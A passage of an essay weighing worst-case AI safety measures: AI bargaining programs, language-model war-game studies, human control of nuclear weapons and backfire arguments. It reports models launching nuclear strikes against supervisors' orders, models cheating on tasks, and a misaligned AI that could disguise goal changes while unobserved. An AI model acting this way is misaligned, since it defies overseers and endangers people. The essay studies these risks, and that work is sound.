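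DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which an agent avoids all three risks. In their model, each party submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. If the programs' demands conflict, each program outputs a set of outcomes it would accept instead, which it can choose after reading the other program. A rule known to both then picks an outcome from the overlap between the sets. If there is no overlap, the original conflict goes ahead.

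In an example of the model, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first person values the three possible times at 3, 1 and 1, the second values them at 1, 3 and 1, and both get 0 if there is no meeting. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite time, there is no meeting. Each can safely offer the third time as a fallback, because the other person would get 1 from it, the same as if they conceded completely, so the offer doesn't reward the other side for being stubborn.

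An outcome is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse. The general result is that each party expects to do at least as well with a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 instead of 0.

The value of this guarantee depends on which deals are possible. In the example with 100 units, if the only peaceful deals are 60–40 and 40–60, each AI is sure of at least 40 instead of 10. But if a deal could give everything to one side, the lowest efficient payoff is zero, so the guarantee is worse than the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the parties may sometimes get no more than the guaranteed minimum.

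The assumptions are strong. The parties choose their programs independently, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. If two programs seem equally good to a party, it picks the one that leaves more room for agreement. The most doubtful assumption is that each party is certain nobody will treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this is that a party can withhold the fallback from anyone who treats it worse, which removes the benefit of doing so.

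DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges that this argument has gaps. An outsider might base its demands on something crude, such as whether its opponent uses these agreements at all. The published algorithm also offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. There seems to be a simple fix, but nobody has confirmed that it works. The 2024 result is best read as showing that selfish agents could have good reason to adopt such agreements, not as evidence that real AI systems will.

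### Would advanced AIs work this out themselves?

An AI capable of waging a catastrophic war could surely understand the relevant game theory, and DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help. The reason to work on these methods now is that earlier AIs, or the people supervising them, might make the methods unusable first.

Some of this could happen through haste. An early AI might make a crude commitment that its successors can't undo, and surrogate goals may only work if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Sensible-looking safety rules could also cause it. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

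DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because a misaligned AI would benefit from any rule that let it rewrite its goals while nobody was watching, and it might disguise another change as a surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni has found that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with a lot of background material. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, as the agenda partly acknowledges, but it is more relevant to the AIs that will help people make the first important commitments. The agenda's modest immediate plans include testing whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, checking whether explanatory material improves their answers, and persuading companies to keep these methods available where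 doing so takes little effort.

The chance that advanced AIs would adopt such agreements anyway reduces the value of this work but doesn't eliminate it. If that chance is 90%, the work can make a difference only in the other 10% of cases, and it would fail in some of those.

### Language models in war games

Researchers can already observe how language models behave in simulated crises, and the first well-known studies date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations, with options that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the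 United States and China, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't prevent this.

The most detailed recent experiment is Project Kahn. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

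At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won, but in games with one, it used them every time and won 75%. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the next. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. This is an extreme case of uncertainty about the other side, because Gemini's prediction fitted everything it had seen.

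These results are striking, but the games were artificial. Every game had a winner, so a concession may have looked like a step towards defeat, whereas a real leader can often give way and stay in power. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the effect of its scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger but simpler test. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of which concerned escalation. Varying the countries and wording, and asking each question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in under 2%.

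GPT-5.2, which was tested in both experiments, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. The rates aren't directly comparable, because each game gave it about 16 chances on average to use nuclear weapons, against an opponent that was also escalating. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's answers to single questions don't reliably predict what it would do in a long crisis.

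The answers also varied between attempts. A model gave the same answer on all five attempts for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts but not others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy between countries. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

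Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of the only nuclear-armed country in an invented dispute. The researcher scripted nine rounds of escalation and let each model decide the last. A nuclear launch would win the game with no risk of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

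The experiments are good evidence that language models give unstable and sometimes alarming advice in a crisis. They are weaker evidence about wars between future AIs, because the models couldn't read each other's code or make binding commitments, and nobody offered them a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni plans to use settings like Project Kahn to test whether models would accept such an improvement.

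### Promises to keep people in control

Nuclear conflicts are the most important ones for AI to stay out of today. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

These states have been much less willing to support an international rule. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which isn't legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China,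 India and Pakistan abstained.

A government can vote against the resolution without wanting machines to launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a general dislike of international controls on AI. The US delegation had complained that a companion resolution might lead to a "global governance regime" for AI.

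Efforts to include similar language in an established treaty process also failed. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). InDepthNews reported that the final draft no longer included a passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts.

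President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine had boycotted the conference (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

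Even if everyone kept such a promise, a president could personally approve a launch after spending only a few minutes on a warning, an analysis and a list of options that AI systems had prepared. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's data analysis. Kimball warns that the speed this makes possible could weaken human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. Governments that want real control therefore also need to test the AI systems that advise them and give people enough time to question the advice.

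### How far the case from human lives goes

The case for keeping AI from helping to start a nuclear war doesn't depend on premises about digital minds or the distant future, because such a war would kill people who are alive now. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century, which is far from tiny. The US values preventing one death at $7 million, so a war that killed a million people would be a loss of $7 trillion. Reducing its probability by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $70 million.

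The same reasoning applies to future AIs when their conflicts would hurt people. Two AI systems could fight over factories and power stations, or attack each other's computers and shut down hospitals in the process. People can want to prevent this without believing that the systems themselves can suffer. But the reasoning doesn't cover a war between AIs far from Earth, or one that begins after humanity has died out. Counting the harm in those cases requires caring about other minds that might suffer.

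The measures also differ. Requiring human approval helps only while people still control the AIs. Safe Pareto improvements offer little to nuclear powers today, because their leaders can't read each other's intentions like computer code and wouldn't give up a province after losing a simulated war. An advocate therefore can't count the lives that nuclear safeguards would save as a benefit of research on bargaining between AIs. Justifying that research requires a separate estimate of how likely conflicts between AIs are and how many people they would kill.

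### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a group of governments that regulates all the leading AI developers is considering two programmes. The decision-maker in this example has to cover more than one developer, because an agreement about bargaining needs at least two parties. All the figures are invented except the $7 million per death.

The crisis programme would cost $50 million. It would test AI advisers in simulated crises and give officials time to question their advice, preventing 10% of the wars that bad AI advice would otherwise help start.

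The bargaining programme would cost $5 million and try to keep safe Pareto improvements available to advanced AIs. Suppose such an agreement could make half of all destructive conflicts between AI systems almost harmless. Suppose also that, in those cases, there is a 20% chance that the AIs would fail to adopt an agreement unaided, and a 10% chance that the programme would correct this failure. The programme would then remove 1% of the expected harm (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01).

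| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Benefit of the crisis programme | Benefit of the bargaining programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad AI advice helps start a war that kills 100,000 people | 1 in 1,000 | $700 billion | $70 million | 0 |
| A conflict between AI systems kills 100,000 people | 1 in 1,000 | $700 billion | 0 | $7 million |
| A conflict between AI systems causes mass suffering | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | 0 | $1 million |
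| A conflict between AI systems causes astronomical suffering | 1 in a billion | $10²² | 0 | $100 billion |

The crisis programme is worth $20 million more than it costs, and none of its benefit comes from the tail of extreme outcomes. It is still worthwhile if the harm counted is capped at any level above $500 billion, which corresponds to about 71,000 deaths. The governments' own chance of preventing the war is 1 in 10,000.

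With every row included, the bargaining programme seems worth 20,000 times its cost. A probability cut-off of one in a million removes the astronomical row and leaves a benefit of $8 million, still more than the programme costs. Capping harm at $700 billion as well reduces the benefit from mass suffering to $70,000 and the total to about $7.1 million. The governments' own chance of averting the deadly conflict is 1 in 100,000, so this argument isn't tail-dependent.

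The case for the programme depends on the 20% chance that the AIs would fail to adopt an agreement unaided. If only the deadly conflict counts, the programme breaks even when that chance is about 14%. At 5%, the benefit would be $1.75 million, less than the programme costs. Somebody who also counted astronomical suffering would fund it even if they were 99.99% sure that the AIs would adopt an agreement by themselves.

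The probability of the deadly conflict matters just as much, and there is no record of past conflicts between AI systems to estimate it from. A sceptic who put it at 1 in 10,000 would calculate a benefit of $700,000 from that row and reject the programme at this price.

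## Counting the costs, the possible harm and the alternatives given up

In the worked examples so far, each measure had an invented price and could only help or do nothing. Real measures also have less visible costs, and some could do harm.

### What a measure costs

For a developer, the most obvious cost is engineers' time. If ten engineers who each cost $400,000 a year spend six months on a safeguard, their time costs $2 million. Lost performance can cost more, because the loss continues for as long as the system is in use. If a safeguard makes an AI system that earns $5 billion a year refuse 1 in 500 of the tasks that customers pay for, the company loses about $10 million a year. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no published ones for worst-case measures.

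Research is cheap by comparison. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. The money would help it hire up to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep a year's reserves.

For small research budgets, a cut-off for ignoring small probabilities is a bigger obstacle than the price. If mass suffering would be as bad as a loss of $10 trillion, as in the earlier illustrations, research costing $400,000 would pay for itself by lowering the probability of mass suffering by 1 in 25 million. But someone who ignores chances below one in a million would disregard a reduction that small. They would need the research to have an effect 25 times as large, which would be worth $10 million.

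### Allowing for backfire

Suppose a measure has probability h of reducing the expected harm by D and probability b of increasing it by D. Its expected benefit is then (h − b) × D.

For example, suppose a risk has an expected harm of $1 billion and a measure would either raise or lower that harm by 10%, so D is $100 million. The measure costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of helping.

| Chance of backfire (b) | h − b | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
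| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | $10 million | $8 million |
| 6% | 4% | $4 million | $2 million |
| 8% | 2% | $2 million | 0 |
| 12% | −2% | −$2 million | −$4 million |

An error of two percentage points in b can turn a good investment into one that only breaks even, and nobody can estimate b that precisely for AI systems that don't exist yet. Such errors matter much less when a measure is far more likely to help than to harm. If h were 50%, the measure would be worthwhile for any b below 48%. Macé and colleagues consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm, so the case for it is sensitive to small errors in b.

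A backfire may also do more harm than a success would do good. If the harm were twice as large, the benefit would be (h − 2b) × D, and a 6% chance of backfire would already make the measure harmful. A measure could also worsen a different outcome from the one it targets. For instance, a measure against extreme suffering could make human extinction more likely. The calculation therefore has to start from a list of outcomes that includes those the measure might worsen.

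### Can alignment research make a near miss more likely?

Brian Tomasik, whom Gloor credited with the central thought behind fail-safe measures, argues on the website Reducing Suffering that alignment research could increase the risk of a near miss. Without any such research, an AI might maximise something like paperclips, but a near miss would be almost impossible because nobody would have pointed the AI towards human values. With perfect research, there would be no miss. The risk is therefore highest somewhere in between. More research increases it until humanity passes that point, and nobody knows whether humanity has.

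One of Tomasik's everyday examples is an email sent to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, during the 2016 US presidential election. The email was designed to steal his password. When an aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", and the attackers got into the account. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or a meaningless one would have prevented the theft.

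Tomasik also gives a rough calculation. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, while an AI with a flipped sign would create all of it. Teaching AI to care about suffering can remove at most that millionth, so it does more harm than good if its chance of causing a flipped sign is above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering is harmful overall.

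The calculation itself depends on unlikely, extreme outcomes. Suppose the ordinary future contains 1 unit of suffering and the maximum possible is a million units. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a flipped sign then adds 10 units of expected suffering, ten times the most that concern for suffering could prevent. If harm is capped at 1,000 units, the same chance adds only 0.01 units. Anyone who rejects tiny probabilities of enormous harm as a reason for safety measures should also reject them as a reason against those measures.

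Milder near misses, in which an AI tries to create happy minds but gets happiness slightly wrong, are harder to dismiss. But Tomasik doubts that near misses would cause more suffering overall than other failures. An AI that had learned most human values might avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if that were useful.

Tomasik concludes that people worried about near misses can probably do more by studying how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research. This supports some worst-case measures, such as Yudkowsky's separation principle. It also suggests that developers who want to give an AI more compassion should first make sure they would catch a sign error.

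### Helping the climber to a higher fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a broader argument that safety measures do harm. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would improve her grip, but she would then fall from higher up, so anyone who cares about her should refuse to give it to her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

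1. A serious failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

A fail-safe measure seems to limit the damage from a failure rather than make failure less likely. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary ways of limiting damage can be valuable, but they doubt that these would do much against a very powerful AI, because effects that are easy to cause can take extremely precise intervention to undo. They also think that limiting the damage will usually affect when failures happen. For example, climbers might climb higher if they can see a mattress at the foot of the cliff.

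In a made-up example, damage grows with the square of an AI's power, so a failure at level 10 does 100 units of damage. A fail-safe that halves the damage reduces this to 50. But if developers feel reassured and reach level 15 before the first failure, the damage is 225 ÷ 2 = 112.5 units, more than the 100 without a fail-safe. The fail-safe helps only if the first failure comes before about level 14.

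Cappelen and colleagues add that a measure could do harm just by making the timing of failure more variable. In the same example, if failure is equally likely at level 5 or level 15, the average damage is 125 units, even though the average level is still 10.

The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to reject. Suppose a serious failure has an 80% chance of ever happening and would do 100 units of damage. A safeguard that lowers this chance to 40% but raises the damage to 150 units reduces the expected damage from 80 units to 60. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, which they think unlikely because safety, unlike destruction, needs fine control. This is a good reason to worry about extremely powerful AI, but it doesn't make failure certain.

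Looking only at the first failure can also be misleading. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but point out that a small AI disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. That seems plausible, and it gives developers a reason not to let safeguards hide failures. For example, a monitor that hands a task to a backup model should also alert people that something went wrong.

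Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less harmful. Handles fixed to the cliff would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She might climb higher because of them and still be safer.

### Not knowing whether a measure helps or harms

These arguments concern harms that somebody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that the harms nobody has thought of raise a deeper problem for anyone who wants to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space or time. To prefer one action on these grounds, a person needs some reason to believe that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would prefer it too. People who understand the consequences only in very broad terms have no such reason. DiGiovanni thinks we are in this position with every choice, because many consequences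 have never occurred to anybody and the rest are too vague to weigh.

An earlier essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), applied this reasoning to AI control, which means limiting the damage that misaligned AI systems can do while people use them. Its calculation, in which all the numbers are deliberate guesses, divides the long-term future into four possibilities: the values of rogue AIs become permanent, those of benevolent people do, those of malevolent people do, or something else happens.

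In one version, work on control makes the rogue future 2 percentage points less likely and the benevolent one 1 point more likely, with the remaining point going mostly to "something else". If the benevolent future is worth 2 units and the rogue one 0.7, the work has a net value of +0.0058. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people are stubborn about moral questions, the net value falls to −0.0122.

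In another version, the work reduces the chance of the rogue future by 0.2 points. The net value is positive if the benevolent future becomes more likely by the same amount, but negative if four-fifths of that probability shifts to other outcomes, such as a war with new weapons that prevents anyone from settling space. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose between these guesses or average them.

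This worry remains even if the risk has a moderate probability. Suppose people know only that h − b in the backfire example lies between −2% and 4%. The measure's expected benefit before costs is then between −$2 million and $4 million. If the outcome is ten times as likely, D is also ten times as large, and the range becomes −$20 million to $40 million. The higher probability increases the possible benefit and harm but doesn't show whether the measure helps. Removing the tail doesn't settle this either, because a measure can also backfire in ordinary cases.

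The most common reply is that unknown effects cancel out. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* defends the view that consequences we know nothing about give us no reason to act either way, so we should decide based on the ones we can see. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way the unknown effects point is not evidence that they balance exactly. Each new consideration we discover should change our view of those still undiscovered, so we can no longer assume that they balance.

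In a different reply, Lewis argues that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so people's guesses about which actions are best should also be better than chance. DiGiovanni responds that a good record on events a few years ahead is weak evidence of accuracy about the far future, where researchers have repeatedly found considerations that reversed earlier conclusions. *A case for ignoring unawareness* more pragmatically recommends relying on simpler, more robust arguments.

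This debate is unsettled. In August 2026, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results* the winners of a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Elliott Thornley, who also co-wrote the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, won first prize out of 76 entries. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had "not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument is sound.

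DiGiovanni's argument could undermine the case for every attempt to improve the world as a whole, including malaria prevention and ordinary alignment research. It is a bigger problem for worst-case measures whose benefits lie mostly in the distant future. It weakens the case for precautions by developers much less, because DiGiovanni accepts that people can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion, and a developer's duty not to expose others to careless risks seems to be another.

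### Setting aside what nobody can judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to act despite such uncertainty. Roughly, people should look for the largest group of those affected for whom they can tell which option is better, and choose that option.

In one example, a donor can pay for malaria nets, which are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant the wish of a sick child, which is worth 1 unit. Future generations get 50 units if the world's resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish. If the donor buys nets, it could be between 30% and 80%, because the nets might lead to a larger population. The expected value is therefore 6 units for granting the wish and between −60 and 15 units for buying nets, so the donor can't say which is better overall. But the nets are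 clearly better for the two children taken together, so under bracketing the donor should buy the nets.

Awkwardly, bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. For series of decisions, Kollin and colleagues offer a version that can't lead someone to give up value for nothing, but they aren't confident that it is the best one.

If this approach is right, it tends to favour near-term benefits. Kollin and colleagues doubt that people can avoid the problem by trying to influence events that would fix the course of the future, because such attempts can also backfire. Research on new pathogens could help someone make a weapon, and cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence.

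For worst-case measures, bracketing has much the same effect as removing the tail. The cut-off excludes astronomical suffering because it is improbable, while bracketing would exclude it because nobody can tell whether a measure makes it more or less likely. The sign checks in the earlier example are still justified under either approach, because avoiding wasted training runs and harm to users is reason enough to do them. The research on bargaining between AIs is harder to justify, because even its nearer benefits depend on how future AIs would respond.

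### Checking whether a measure is robust

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni separates two easily confused questions. One is whether the change a measure aims for would be good. The other is whether the measure would move its target in the intended direction without causing a larger harm elsewhere. DiGiovanni credits the framework to Anni Leskelä.

A measure can pass on one question and fail on the other. A sign check does well on both, because nearly everyone would agree that having fewer AIs with inverted objectives is good, and engineers can confirm that the check catches a deliberate error and changes little else. Reducing spite does well on the first question but less well on the second, since the effect of training may not last. A measure to help people keep control of space settlement might fail on the first because, according to DiGiovanni, it is unclear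 whether a future run by people would be better than one run by misaligned AI.

A measure that works as intended can still have side effects, such as making a company complacent about other dangers. But this effect would have to be large to count against a sign check, and companies already run many routine tests without treating them as proof that a system is safe.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies robustness as a subject in its own right. Its *2025 Plans* introduced "strategic readiness", an agenda for studying when and how a measure would reliably reduce s-risks. The methods include scenario planning and modelling what a measure would do in each scenario. In its review of that year, the Center warned that many intuitive approaches could have unintended consequences, possibly including its own work on model personas and safe Pareto improvements. It planned to study under what conditions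 people could safely put that work into practice, and which events would show that the time had come.

This caution is to the organisation's credit, and it suggests that some of the measures aren't ready to use. But much of the research is not public, so outsiders can't check it. Studying a measure is usually safer than using it, and may be worth paying for even before anyone knows whether the measure would help.

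### Worth doing or a top priority?

A measure that passes all these tests may still not be the best use of the money. The earlier examples compared each benefit with a price in dollars, which is roughly how a government decides whether a regulation is worth its cost. A funder with a fixed budget for AI safety has to apply a harder test, because paying for one programme means giving up another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation has $5 million and two proposals that would each use all of it. In each of the two suffering outcomes below, the fail-safe programme has a 20% chance of preventing the suffering and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, so it reduces the expected harm by 15%. It doesn't prevent any deaths. The alignment programme reduces the expected harm of every outcome by 1%.

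| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Benefit of the fail-safe programme | Benefit of the alignment programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misaligned AI kills a million people | 1 in 1,000 | $7 trillion | 0 | $70 million |
| A misaligned AI causes mass suffering | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $15 million | $1 million |
| A misaligned AI causes astronomical suffering | 1 in a billion | $10²² | $1.5 trillion | $100 billion |

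Without the last row, the fail-safe programme is worth $15 million, three times its cost. The foundation's own chance of preventing mass suffering is 1 in 500,000, which is above the cut-off. The programme is therefore worth doing. But the alignment programme is worth $71 million, so the foundation should choose that one and fund the fail-safe programme only if it finds another $5 million.

Restoring the last row reverses the ranking and makes the fail-safe programme seem about 15 times as valuable as the alignment programme. The tail isn't needed to show that the fail-safe programme is worth its cost, but it is needed to show that the programme should come first. An advocate who has shown that the programme is worth its cost can easily slip into claiming that it should come first.

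An advocate can also defend the second claim without relying on the tail. The fail-safe programme ranks first if the probability of mass suffering is above 1 in 20,000, which is five times the figure in the table. The advocate in the earlier illustration put it at 1 in 1,000, which would make the fail-safe programme worth $1.5 billion and the alignment programme $170 million. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that informed people dispute, and the fail-safe programme would also lose first place if it were much less effective than the table assumes.

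The fail-safe programme is harder to justify when the alternative is reducing the risk of extinction. If the first outcome killed all eight billion people instead of a million, the loss would be $56,000 trillion at $7 million per death. Reducing its expected harm by 1% would then be worth $560 billion. The fail-safe programme would match that only if the probability of mass suffering were about 40%. Capping harm at $10 trillion would lower the required probability to about 1 in 14,000, but only by treating the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than mass suffering. The cap is therefore a poor way to rank outcomes that are both terrible and reasonably likely.

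Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability, which would justify giving the two similar attention. 80,000 Hours focuses on extinction, partly because it guesses that worse outcomes are much less likely, but says that work on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

### Does neglect change the ranking?

Advocates often reply that worst-case measures deserve priority because so few people work on them. Gloor argued in 2016 that some people should take care of the biggest risks while others aim for the best outcome. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly argues that policy largely overlooks large-scale suffering, including suffering caused by AI that follows humanity's present values.

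The first projects in a neglected field may achieve more than another project in a crowded one. Suppose, for illustration, that within each field every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, and that alignment receives $1 billion a year and worst-case measures $5 million. An extra $1 million would increase the worst-case budget by 20% and the alignment budget by 0.1%. It would therefore do as much good in worst-case measures as in alignment even if doubling the alignment budget did about 200 times as much good as doubling the worst-case budget.

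How neglected each field is can change a ranking based on the fields' overall importance, but it shouldn't change the comparison in the table. The table's figures are already estimates of what an extra $5 million would achieve, so multiplying them by a factor for neglect would count neglect twice.

A field can also be neglected because there is little useful work to do in it yet. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer promising opportunities to reduce s-risks than to work on its top problems. If good projects are scarce, the first million dollars might do more good than the fifth, and a large increase in funding could exceed what those projects can use.

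Some of the work is also becoming less neglected, because it overlaps with ordinary safety research. The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original study of emergent misalignment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others followed it up. The Center also led work on inoculation prompting. It reports that Anthropic separately found that the technique stops models from learning to cheat on their tasks and from becoming more broadly misaligned as a result.

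A measure is easier to justify when it also serves a company's everyday interests, since the company can adopt it for those reasons and treat any protection against extreme suffering as a bonus. But a donor who funds such a measure can claim less credit for it. If the company would have discovered the same technique a year later, the donor's money has bought one year of its benefits. The case for outside funding is strongest for valuable work that companies have little reason to do themselves, such as research on how AIs from rival companies would bargain.

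### Suspiciously convenient conclusions

Lewis, who defended acting on one-in-a-million risks, has also warned against conclusions that are too convenient. In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. This would be a surprising coincidence, and Eleanor may suspect that Oliver simply likes opera.

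An option that is excellent for one aim will often be fairly good for a related aim, but it will seldom be the best for both. For example, tennis players with fast serves tend to be good, but the player with the fastest serve is rarely the best.

The same suspicion applies to anyone who adopted worst-case measures because of astronomical suffering, then gave up that premise and still found the same measures to be the top priority. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best ways to prevent the worst imaginable outcomes were also the best ways to prevent ordinary AI failures. It would be much less surprising if some of them were worth the effort for that purpose, especially those that take little work, such as sign checks.

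*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* disputes Lewis's point in a related debate about whether people who care most about the distant future might share priorities with people who don't. It gives several weak reasons to think that such agreement would not be surprising. Such reasons might also apply here, because a careful company would probably run many of the same checks whether it feared lawsuits or s-risks. Lewis himself notes that a biased person can still be right, so suspicion alone doesn't refute an argument.

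A funder can check for this bias by starting again from the ordinary harms and ranking measures by how well they would prevent AI systems from killing or injuring people, without favouring any field. Among the worst-case measures, sign checks would probably rank high and research on surrogate goals much lower. An advocate who still wanted to put surrogate goals first would need to give a separate reason, such as evidence that destructive conflicts between AIs are likely.
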